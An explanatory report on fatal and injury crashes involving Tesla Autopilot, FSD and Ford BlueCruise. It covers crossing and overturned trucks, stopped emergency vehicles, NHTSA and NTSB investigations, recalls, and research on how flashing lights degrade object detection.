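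A fatal crash in Fontana, California, also involved an overturned truck. Around 2:40 a.m. on May 5, 2021, a Model 3 driven by Steven Hendrickson, 35, hit the truck on the 210 Freeway five minutes after it overturned, according to the California Highway Patrol's account in ABC7's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021). NHTSA confirmed in a statement carried by NBC DFW that it had opened a Special Crash Investigation, but it does not appear to have published the results. The Highway Patrol first said that Autopilot was engaged but withdrew the statement a day later, according to InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*.

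The Wall Street Journal later obtained video and partial data from the car and made a film about the crash (transcript hosted by VoiceTube). According to the film, the car was on Autopilot, and Tesla said that Hendrickson had received 19 warnings to keep his hands on the wheel and that the car began braking before the impact. An expert in the film suggests that the software "was not trained on the pictures of an overturned double trailer". This is a reasonable guess, but the expert inferred it from the crash without having inspected the training data. If Tesla is right about the braking, the software responded to something, but too late. Either slow recognition or a braking function that requires a lot of evidence before acting would cause such a delay.

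The same film has more detailed data from another 2021 crash near Los Angeles, in which a Tesla hit a crashed pickup at full speed. An anonymous hacker extracted the raw data. One of the car's cameras registered the pickup when it came into view and another did not, and the car still had not recognised the pickup as it got closer. The anonymous source is a weakness, but the data are direct evidence of a detection failure, which is lacking for the Taiwan and Fontana crashes.

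### Comparing the crashes

| Crash | Truck | Light | Road | System response | Driver response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Upright, crossing | Bright afternoon | Divided highway with cross traffic | None | None | Full NTSB report, vehicle data |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Upright, crossing | Dark, just before twilight | Divided highway with cross traffic | None; detection inconsistent | None | NTSB brief, vehicle data, video |
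| Warrenton, 2023 | Upright, turning across | Evening daylight | Rural highway with cross traffic | Not published | Not published | NHTSA paragraph, police findings |
| Taiwan, 2020 | On its side, roof facing car | Morning daylight | Motorway | Unknown | Braked late, by his account | Video, driver's statement |
| Fontana, 2021 | On its side | Night | Motorway | Braked before impact, according to Tesla | Unknown | Police account, press analysis of partial data |

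The road column is the most relevant to prevention. Limiting Autopilot to roads without cross traffic would have kept it off at all three crossing-truck sites. The limit would have made no difference in Taiwan or at Fontana, where the crashes happened on the type of road that Tesla recommended. To avoid an overturned truck, either the car has to detect a large obstacle that it may never have been trained to classify, or the driver has to be watching.

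Crossing trucks are also a more common sight than overturned ones. Security officers at the Delray Beach farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles went in or out of its gate every day. Most drivers will rarely, if ever, come upon a truck lying across a motorway. With only two crashes, both poorly documented, it is hard to tell whether overturned trucks are a persistent weakness of the software or whether these drivers were unlucky.

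Three deaths under crossing trailers do not give a crash rate either. Suppose a car on Autopilot drives under a crossing trailer once every billion miles. If the software never changes, a fleet will have about one such crash in its first billion miles and ten in the next ten billion. An unrepaired weakness in a growing fleet would be expected to cause repeated crashes like these, even if each trip was very unlikely to end in one.

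Later cases are hard to count because Tesla withholds crash details. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 crash reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, about 85% of the industry's total. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* found that Tesla had blacked out the crash description on virtually all of them, along with the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no descriptions. Another Tesla could have gone under a crossing trailer since Warrenton with little more than the town, month, road type and speed appearing in the public data.

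## Tesla crashes into stopped emergency vehicles

Between January 2018 and January 2022, Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control hit at least 16 emergency and road-maintenance vehicles on American highways. Yet a fire engine parked at a crash scene, like an overturned truck, should be easier for a car to handle than a crossing trailer, and it has flashing lights to attract attention.

The best-documented of these crashes happened in Culver City, California, at 8:40 a.m. on January 22, 2018. Firefighters were dealing with a collision on Interstate 405, and their truck stood diagonally across the southbound carpool lane with its emergency lights on. A 2014 Model S on Autopilot hit the back of the truck at 31 mph. Nobody was in the truck, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

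The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The Tesla was following a large SUV or pickup at a steady 21 mph, and the gap shrank from 148 to 108 feet as the vehicle in front slowed. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle moved into the next lane to go round the fire truck. With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla's cruise control accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph. The car detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded the forward collision warning (FCW), but automatic emergency braking (AEB) did not activate.

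### Why a lane change ahead is difficult

Engineers call this a cut-out scenario. The lead vehicle sets the following car's speed and blocks much of its view ahead. When the lead vehicle leaves the lane, the software has to find whatever that vehicle was hiding and decide whether it is a real obstacle. The radar has never recorded the fire truck moving, so the software can easily discard its echo. The camera has only just gained a clear view of the truck, and sees it at an angle.

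When the car ahead slows down and then changes lanes, a human driver can infer that its driver probably had a reason. The Tesla's cruise control followed a simpler rule and returned to the set speed when it detected no lead vehicle.

The NTSB noted that a stationary vehicle revealed when the lane ahead clears is in view only briefly, which makes it hard for the system to assess the threat. At Culver City, though, speeds were low, and the Tesla was roughly 115 to 145 feet from the truck when the lane cleared. From 21 mph, braking at 0.5 g would have stopped it in about 30 feet. It could have held its speed for two seconds while the software checked the object and still had room to stop. Accelerating took away that room and made the crash worse, since an impact at 31 mph has more than twice the energy of one at 21 mph.

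Investigators could not determine which sensor caused the delay because the camera data were unavailable. AEB again needed the camera and radar to agree, and Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. The back corner of a fire truck may well be such a shape, but the radar could equally have caused the delay.

The driver had not read the owner's manual, which warned about cut-outs. He told investigators that he liked using Autopilot in carpool lanes because other cars seldom changed lanes there. He had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and the car had detected no force from his hands on the wheel for 3 minutes 41 seconds. In slow traffic, the software allowed ten minutes without detected force before showing a warning. Tesla later cut that limit to two minutes. In response to the NTSB's findings, the company said drivers using Autopilot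 remained safer than those driving without it (Fortune, 2019).

The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, his use of it in ways Tesla had warned against, and a design that allowed him to disengage from driving. Other carmakers' systems also had trouble with stationary vehicles. In 2018, Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, included cut-outs, in which the car ahead changes lanes to reveal a stationary vehicle, in a preliminary evaluation of adaptive cruise control. The NTSB reported that several models performed inadequately in tests with stationary vehicles, including some tests with no lane change.

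### Eleven, twelve or sixteen crashes

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, on August 13, 2021. In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), the agency listed eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes, injuring 17 people and killing one. Most happened after dark. The scenes had warnings such as flashing vehicle lights, flares, cones and an illuminated arrow board.

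NHTSA later revised this number several times. It counted twelve crashes when it wrote to Tesla for information on August 31 (NHTSA, 2021), presumably because it had added one in Orlando that month. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, and gave the total as 16. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), investigators had added six crashes to the original eleven and removed one, at Laguna Beach, where the parked vehicle had been out of traffic with no lights on. Three of the six had occurred after the inquiry began, and the other three were older crashes that NHTSA had learned about belatedly, two of them from Tesla's answer to an information request.

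The summary box in the 2022 document shows 14 crashes because it lists the two from Tesla on a separate line. At least one of the 16 crashes was not into a police car, ambulance or fire engine but into a crash attenuator truck, a road-maintenance vehicle with a crushable rear end that protects a work site from traffic. When NHTSA closed the investigation in 2024, it grouped emergency-scene crashes with other frontal impacts and gave no new total for them. So 16 remains the best official count, but it covers only crashes that NHTSA knew about by mid-2022.

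In most of the 16 crashes, forward collision warning activated immediately before impact. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the first impact. NHTSA still included these crashes in its investigation because it counted any crash in which Autopilot had been on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds.

These figures suggest that the software usually detected something in the road, but much too late. Automatic braking at 0.8 g in the last half second before impact slows the car by only about 9 mph. A car traveling at 65 mph would still hit at about 56 mph, and the crash would be only slightly less severe.

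Drivers had more time than that, since the emergency scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact in the crashes with video. At 65 mph, a car travels about 760 feet in eight seconds, and an attentive driver could stop in about 320 feet under the assumptions used for Williston. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although all eleven cars had recorded the driver's hands on the wheel before the crash. Nine of the cars showed the driver no reminder until the last minute before impact, and four of those showed none at all during that final use of Autopilot.

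So most of these drivers were meeting the car's monitoring requirements. All 16 crashes also happened on controlled-access highways, the kind of road for which Tesla recommended Autopilot. Restricting Autopilot by road type would therefore not have prevented them, though it might have prevented the crashes at Williston and Delray Beach.

### Can flashing lights hide a vehicle?

Since most of the first eleven crashes happened after dark, the emergency vehicles' flashing lights are an obvious possible cause. A bright light scatters inside a camera's lens and produces flare, which can wash out the shape of a vehicle.

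Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, tested this with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds, with red and blue emergency lights off for the first half and on for the second, and ran four widely available object detectors on every frame. A detector gives each object a confidence score from 0 to 1, and software normally ignores objects that score below a chosen threshold. With the lights off, the scores for the car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and three detectors' scores dropped below 0.4 at times. One detector scored the car at 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and at 0.03 in a frame with them on.

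The researchers found similar fluctuations in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras and a smartphone. They also used a light sensor to measure one set of blue lights, whose brightness pulsed about 1.3 times a second. The detectors' confidence rose and fell at the same rate, which is good evidence that the flashing caused the fluctuation.

The size of the effect depended on the lights. Across 14 flash patterns, one detector had little trouble with a blue set, but with a red and blue set about 20% of its scores fell below 0.4. Darkness made the effect worse. In videos taken around dusk from 5 metres away, the same detector's lowest score fell from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in complete darkness. Tracking software did not make up for the losses.

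Flare could plausibly make a camera miss a police car at night, but it probably cannot explain the crashes on its own. The Tesla camera in these tests recorded 36 frames a second, so a detector that lost the vehicle in 20% of frames would still detect it in about 230 of the 288 frames in an eight-second approach. Flare could delay braking if the software required a long unbroken run of detections or a matching radar detection. The Culver City crash happened in the morning, when flare should matter least, and followed a lane change that explains much of the delay.

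Feldman and colleagues did not have access to Tesla's detector, and they acknowledge that it may behave differently. They used detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs, whereas a carmaker can train on video from its own fleet. Their results show a weakness in common detectors that is worth looking for in Tesla's. They sent the findings to Tesla, which replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fell outside its programme for reporting security bugs. NHTSA replied that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights in some circumstances.

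The team also lacked training data. Police cars with their lights on are a familiar sight on the road, but BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images, had no suitable pictures of emergency lights flashing at night. The researchers therefore added artificial lights to about 27,500 of its night-time images, retrained detectors on them, and combined the detectors with a filter that removes flare. For two detectors, this raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lower end of the confidence range by 0.33, but those figures don't separate the effect of the altered pictures from that of the filter.

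Tesla sent out a software update in autumn 2021 to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light, according to *An investigation into 16 Tesla 'Autopilot' car crashes just got more serious* (Krisher, 2022). NHTSA had already asked Tesla how Autopilot detected flashing lights, flares, cones, reflective vests and vehicles parked at an angle. On October 12 it also asked about the update and why Tesla had not issued a recall. A recall would have required Tesla to describe a defect publicly and report how many cars had received the fix.

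No one has published a measurement of how well the update worked. One of the 16 crashes, at Desert Center, California, happened in January 2022, after Tesla released the update. NHTSA did not report whether that car had the new software or whether the vehicle it hit had flashing lights.

### The 956 crashes

NHTSA closed EA22-002 on April 25, 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. Investigators studied 446 in detail, using video and vehicle data. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions, with video and logs for some.

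| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost traction, usually leaving the road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving Beta crash | 75 | 1 |
| Evidence too limited to classify | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
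| Other | 37 | 0 |

The agency based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. The 211 frontal impacts caused 14 deaths and 49 injuries. They include the emergency-scene crashes and many others, such as the Warrenton crash and one in North Carolina in which a Model Y traveling at highway speed hit a child getting off a school bus.

For 109 of the 143 frontal impacts in the detailed group, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before the crash. It would have been visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 crashes (54%), including 19 with at least 10 seconds. The driver would have had 2 to 5 seconds in 42 crashes and less than 2 seconds in 8.

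Most drivers still reacted late or not at all. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

These percentages need careful interpretation. Drivers who brake in time usually don't crash, so a sample of crashes will always include many drivers who reacted late, with or without Autopilot. Showing that Autopilot made drivers less attentive would require comparing them with similar drivers on similar roads without it. The timing figures do show that in most of these crashes, the obstacle did not appear too suddenly to avoid.

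We can also learn very little about perception from the figures. NHTSA measured when a person could have seen the hazard, but published no matching data on when the software detected it or how it classified it. The agency accepted that Autopilot sometimes met circumstances beyond its ability to detect objects or plan a path, but did not identify those circumstances individually.

### Why NHTSA blamed driver engagement

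NHTSA concluded that the defect in Teslas that drove into fire engines was the combination of a capable, permissive driving system and weak measures for keeping the driver involved, rather than a failure to recognise fire engines.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so it relies on the driver to catch what it misses. NHTSA said in 2022 that driver misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes that misuse foreseeable. The hands-on-wheel data then became important evidence against the design, because a monitoring system is not measuring attention if drivers can satisfy it and still fail to react to a fire engine that has been visible for eight seconds.

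NHTSA also compared Autopilot with Level 2 systems from other companies and called Tesla an industry outlier. When a driver made a small steering correction, the other systems paused lane centring and then resumed it. Autopilot resisted the correction and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted, which could discourage drivers from steering. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. NHTSA described the result in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

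Keeping drivers attentive also has practical advantages. Of the 467 crashes, 256 involved a loss of traction or an accidental switching-off of Autosteer. Teaching the software to recognise every emergency vehicle would have prevented none of these, but an attentive driver might have prevented many. An attentive driver can also respond to obstacles that are missing from the training data.

The public learned little about why the software responded so late. If only the driver's attention improves, the car will keep failing to detect the same objects, and the driver will have to spot them every time. Research on how people monitor automation gives little reason to expect drivers to do so.

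### Recall 23V838 and its follow-up

Tesla filed recall 23V838 on December 12, 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, almost every Tesla with Autopilot in the United States. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings but agreed to add more warnings.

The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA described in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

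- An optional setting let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting on, accidentally overriding the steering also switched off the cruise control, so the car slowed more noticeably.
- The car became stricter about attention when approaching traffic lights and other controls off the highway.
- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose access to Autopilot for a week.
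- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warnings became larger and moved higher up the screen.

None of these changes made the software better at detecting a stopped vehicle, which is consistent with NHTSA having located the defect elsewhere. But the agency soon had doubts about whether the recall had fixed even that defect, and on the day it closed the main investigation, it opened another, RQ24009, to find out.

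By then NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update, nine of them frontal impacts. The update had therefore not eliminated the problem, but judging whether crashes became less frequent also requires knowing how far those cars had driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a comparison of crash rates.

With the cabin camera covered, testers found no difference in when warnings began with the old and new software. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, the single-pull setting, and could easily reverse it. Testers found they could change this setting while driving.

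Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 cars, about 99% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), dated January 28. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update worked.

### Braking when nothing is there

A simple response would be to make the car brake sooner and on weaker evidence, but that could also make it brake when nothing is in the way. NHTSA opened another investigation, PE22-002, in February 2022 after complaints that 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022 could slow suddenly on an open road, which drivers call "phantom braking".

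NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation on June 29, 2026, reports 25,900 incidents, excluding duplicates. That is about one for every 27 cars, though one car could have had several. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows across the road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about 0.34 g, hard enough to alarm a passenger or a driver close behind. The cruise control caused these slowdowns, not AEB, which sounds a warning when it intervenes.

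NHTSA found no collisions from false braking. The cars stayed in their lanes, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Frontal impacts involved 14 deaths, so at the settings Tesla used, false braking appears to have done much less harm than failing to brake. But a car that made full emergency stops for shadows would be far more dangerous to the traffic behind it, and drivers might switch the system off.

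Some of the data from Tesla was consistent with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Without radar to confirm a detection, the software can respond to what the cameras alone detect, apparently including some shadows.

Tesla released two updates to address the braking problem in February and March 2022, and complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity had inflated the earlier numbers, so the decline in actual braking events may have been smaller. NHTSA closed the case without requiring any action, citing the low demonstrated hazard. It did not report how the updates reduced the braking. Better recognition of shadows would have made the cars safer overall, but if Tesla only raised the amount of evidence needed to trigger braking, the cars may also have become slower to respond to a real fire engine.

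## Ford BlueCruise and stopped cars at night

Fords, like Teslas, have driven into stopped vehicles. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, eight days apart, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. The Fords struck ordinary cars from behind, a Honda in San Antonio and a Hyundai in Philadelphia. Neither the software nor the drivers braked or steered away.

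### What BlueCruise can brake for

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes and describes how the system works. BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. Its hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph, and only on limited-access highways that Ford has approved and mapped in detail. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a separate function that drivers can switch off while still using BlueCruise, but AEB was on in both cars.

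The cruise control and AEB can each brake for a stopped car, but each had a limitation that mattered here. Ford designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford gave the NTSB the usual reason, which is that the car might otherwise brake unnecessarily for signs and bridges. Both Fords were travelling faster than 65 mph, so the cruise control would not have slowed them even if their sensors had detected the stopped cars perfectly.

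AEB has no such cut-off, but it brakes only when a detection reaches the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale of 0 to 5. The software sets this level by combining camera and radar data. Ford said it would not expect the current generation of these systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at high speed, at night, with other vehicles manoeuvring nearby.

A customer would have had trouble learning this from the owner's manual, which said that the collision systems could detect moving or stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach. The manual warned of limited detection of "vehicles at night without tail lights" and weaker performance in the dark, but it did not specifically describe the difficulty with stationary vehicles or mention that the cruise control ignored them above 65 mph.

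### San Antonio, February 24, 2024

At 9:48 p.m., a Mach-E heading east on Interstate 10 at 74.7 mph hit a 1999 Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment. That may be why he had stopped, but investigators could not determine why.

The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. Under the assumptions used for Williston, a driver at that speed needs about 400 feet to stop. A woman driving ahead of the Ford saw the Honda late and changed lanes to avoid it. She estimated that the crash came 5 to 15 seconds later. The NTSB concluded that her car had not been hiding the Honda from the Ford, so this was not a cut-out like the one at Culver City.

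Some of the Honda's lights were probably on, although neither she nor the Ford's driver recalled seeing any. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Police video from after the crash shows the tail lights lit and a hazard light flashing. Investigators also found a stretched filament in one of the rear bulbs, which happens when a crash jolts a filament that is already hot. So the manual's warning about cars without tail lights probably does not apply here.

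Nobody knows what the Ford's sensors detected. The module that should have stored their readings and the forward camera's images recorded nothing about the crash, and no federal rule required it to. Data from other modules show only that AEB was switched on and never requested braking. The software may have missed the Honda completely, or it may have detected the Honda but assigned too low a confidence. The NTSB cites the system's inability "to detect and respond to" the Honda as a contributing cause, but the surviving data establish only that the system did not respond.

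### Philadelphia, March 3, 2024

The data from the second crash are better. At 3:16 a.m., a Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had stopped in that lane, and a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it. Police said the Prius had broken down and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out.

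Shortly before, a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford's BlueCruise module stored readings five times a second for the last two seconds. These readings cover only the "lead vehicle", the one that the software classified as ahead in the Ford's path.

| Time before impact | Lead vehicle recorded |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | Moving, 233 feet ahead and about 16 feet to the right |
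| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | None |
| 0.4 seconds | Stationary, 49 feet ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 seconds | Stationary, 26 feet ahead, confidence 0 |
| Impact | Stationary, confidence 0; collision warning requested |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, already in the next lane and just beyond the Elantra. For about a second after that, the software recorded no lead vehicle, although the Elantra was less than 170 feet away. One second before impact, the forward camera saved a picture of only 160 by 120 pixels, but it shows the back of a car about 100 feet ahead and what appears to be a person standing beside it.

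The software registered the Elantra too late to help much. Full braking at 0.8 g from 49 feet away would have cut the impact speed only to about 63 mph. The forward collision warning (FCW) came in the last fifth of a second before impact, if the driver received it at all.

The camera system never reported a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar. A radar signal alone may not have been enough to trigger AEB. That would explain why the car did not brake in the last half second, but not why the camera system failed to report a car that is visible in its own picture. The camera's self-checks found no blockage. Its classifier may have failed to recognise the Elantra in the dark, or the software may have recognised it but misjudged its position on the curve and so not treated it as the lead vehicle. The confidence figure does not show which happened,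 because the software also gave a 0 to the Genesis, which it had evidently detected.

The report does not establish why detection was late. Investigators did not test whether systems of this generation can detect a stationary car at night at highway speed, but compared the crashes with the tests in use when Ford built the cars. In the American government's rating programme, the stopped-car tests went up to 45 mph for forward collision warning (FCW) and 25 mph for automatic emergency braking (AEB). The European tests went up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in these tests. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were "likely outside the capabilities" of the car's collision systems, based on what the tests had demonstrated rather than on a diagnosis of the software.

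Speed made the Philadelphia crash much harder to avoid. The road's curve and crest limited the view of the Elantra to about 524 feet, or five seconds at 71 mph, and the Genesis may have blocked part of that view. At 45 mph, the same distance takes almost eight seconds. At that speed, the Ford would also have been below the cruise control's 65 mph cut-off and within the speed range where AEB had performed well.

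Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the cruising speed based on speed-limit signs, could have slowed the car. But BlueCruise works without this function, which was evidently off. Even with it on, the driver could have set it to exceed the limit by 20 mph, allowing 65 mph in this work zone.

### What the driver camera missed

After the Williston crash, the NTSB issued recommendations on driver monitoring and road restrictions, but not to Ford, which did not yet sell a Level 2 system. BlueCruise's hands-free mode still had both safeguards. Software limited it to approved highways, and a camera on the steering column tracked the driver's eyes. Both BlueCruise crashes happened on approved highways, and the camera system rated both drivers as attentive in the five seconds before impact.

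The system issued an alert after a driver had looked away from the road for five straight seconds. A glance back as short as 0.2 seconds could restart the count. The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for a total of four seconds, and at the road three times, never for longer than 0.4 seconds. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

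Euro NCAP asks for a warning when a driver has looked away for 10 seconds out of 30, and the count resets only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. This pattern would probably have triggered that warning, but the warning might not have prevented the crash, because the driver had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact and was looking at the screen again within a few seconds of the second.

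In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver as looking through the windshield for the whole five seconds. A picture from the driver camera shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another person sit in the same position in a Mach-E and look at a phone held there, the system classified his gaze as on the road every time. The system was not designed to detect drunkenness, and the NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, compared with Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08.

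A camera still monitors drivers better than the steering-wheel sensors in the Teslas, because it measures where the driver is looking. But a driver can also pass the camera's check by looking towards the road without paying attention to it or being ready to brake.

### Probable causes and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of distraction, likely from the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to the driver's overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors.

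In the Philadelphia crash, the board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distracted, likely by her phone. The board again pointed to overreliance on the system, and this time also to misuse of it. It listed her speed and Ford's poor integration of its speed-control function with BlueCruise as contributing factors. It did not list missed detection, although Philadelphia is the crash with direct evidence of it.

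The board asked Ford to make its driver monitoring count repeated short glances and detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone. It also asked Ford to require automatic emergency braking (AEB) whenever BlueCruise is on, and to allow less speeding. These changes would apply to new vehicles.

Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford told CNN the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The board ruled out the mechanical condition of both cars as a factor, but found deficiencies in how Ford had implemented BlueCruise and monitored drivers. These deficiencies are consistent with Ford's statement, because a cruise control that ignores a stopped car at 72 mph is working as Ford designed it. It is up to NHTSA to decide whether such a design is a safety defect.

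### NHTSA's inquiry

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24012, on April 25, 2024, covering Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA25001, in 2025. EVMagz puts the number of cars at 129,222 and calls this stage a critical step before a possible recall.

By then NHTSA had identified "limitations in the detection of stationary vehicles in certain conditions", according to IoT World Today's *NHTSA Expands Investigation Into Ford's BlueCruise Hands-Free Tech*. The agency mentioned poor lighting and the risk of false detections at long range when the car is travelling above 62 mph. The NTSB's report gives a slightly higher speed, 65 mph. *Ford Mustang Mach-E BlueCruise Investigation Upgraded* puts NHTSA's count at 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports, but this includes similar Ford models, so it does not measure how often BlueCruise misses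 a stopped car.

The inquiry was still open on June 18, 2025, when NHTSA sent Ford *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). The letter cites four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es equipped with BlueCruise, two of them fatal.

### Unfamiliar scene or accepted limit?

Traffic jams are full of stopped cars, and cameras in traffic record the back of a car more often than any other view. It is less common for a car to have been stationary since it first came into view, in a lane where everything else is moving at 70 mph, but this still happens often enough for Ford to have written a rule for it.

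Ford anticipated that its cruise control would encounter stopped cars and decided that, above 65 mph, the risk of braking for a bridge outweighed the benefit of braking for a car. More training images would not change the outcome unless Ford also changed that rule. It is less clear why AEB failed. Ford accepted that it would often fail in these conditions, but the camera's failure to detect the car in Philadelphia could still reflect a gap in its training data, and the report has no information about that data.

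Ford's reasoning about false alarms is sound in itself, and other makers have made similar choices, but combining this design with hands-free driving is a weakness. Ford let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph, so from 65 to 80 mph they could do so while the cruise control was ignoring stationary vehicles. Many American highways have speed limits in or near that range. Capping the hands-free mode at 65 mph would have prevented this overlap without any improvement in perception, but the car would have held up traffic on a 70 mph road. The NTSB did not ask Ford for that cap, but it asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that set maximum speeds according to what a system can do.

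Ford also disclosed the limit less clearly than some competitors, such as Mopar and Tesla, whose manuals warned about cut-outs. The San Antonio driver had bought his Mach-E new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. He could have known BlueCruise well and read the manual without learning that at 75 mph the system would not slow for a stopped car.

A federal standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 will require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars, for most models from September 2029. The system must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in darkness as well as daylight, and must at least activate at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that in the San Antonio crash, if AEB had braked at 1 g from 146 feet away, roughly the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, the Ford would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. According to one study of rear-end crashes that the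 board cites, that difference cuts the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

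## Tesla Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating crashes involving Teslas using Full Self-Driving in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. These conditions degrade the camera image. The objects on the road are ordinary cars and people, but the images of them differ from the clear ones that make up most driving footage, which is a distribution shift in image quality. In the Philadelphia crash, by contrast, the Ford's camera took a recognisable picture of the car ahead one second before the crash, but the software reported no threat.

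Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's more capable driver-assistance software, which steers on city streets as well as highways. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, and it now uses only cameras to detect what is ahead.

### The Rimrock crash

The only death among the crashes under investigation happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. State police said the crash happened just after 5 p.m. on November 27, but NHTSA gives the date as November 28. The police account comes from an Associated Press story quoted in *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*, a post on a cycling-law blog. Two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A 2021 Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and Johna Story, 71, one of the people who had got out. Story died at the scene.

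The sun sets there at about 5:15 p.m. in late November, so it was almost on the horizon. Carscoops described video from the Tesla, obtained by Bloomberg, in which glare makes the road ahead impossible to see. A car in the right lane was slowing, vehicles stood on the right shoulder, and a bystander was waving at traffic to slow down. The Tesla veered left and then back before it hit the 4Runner. The Tesla's driver, Karl Stock, wrote in his police statement that by the time he saw the stopped cars, "I had no place to go".

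Neither Stock nor the officers mentioned FSD in the police report, as Carscoops noted. The evidence that FSD was on comes from Tesla's report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, which the company filed in June 2024, seven months after the crash. It is not clear whether Stock or the software made the car swerve.

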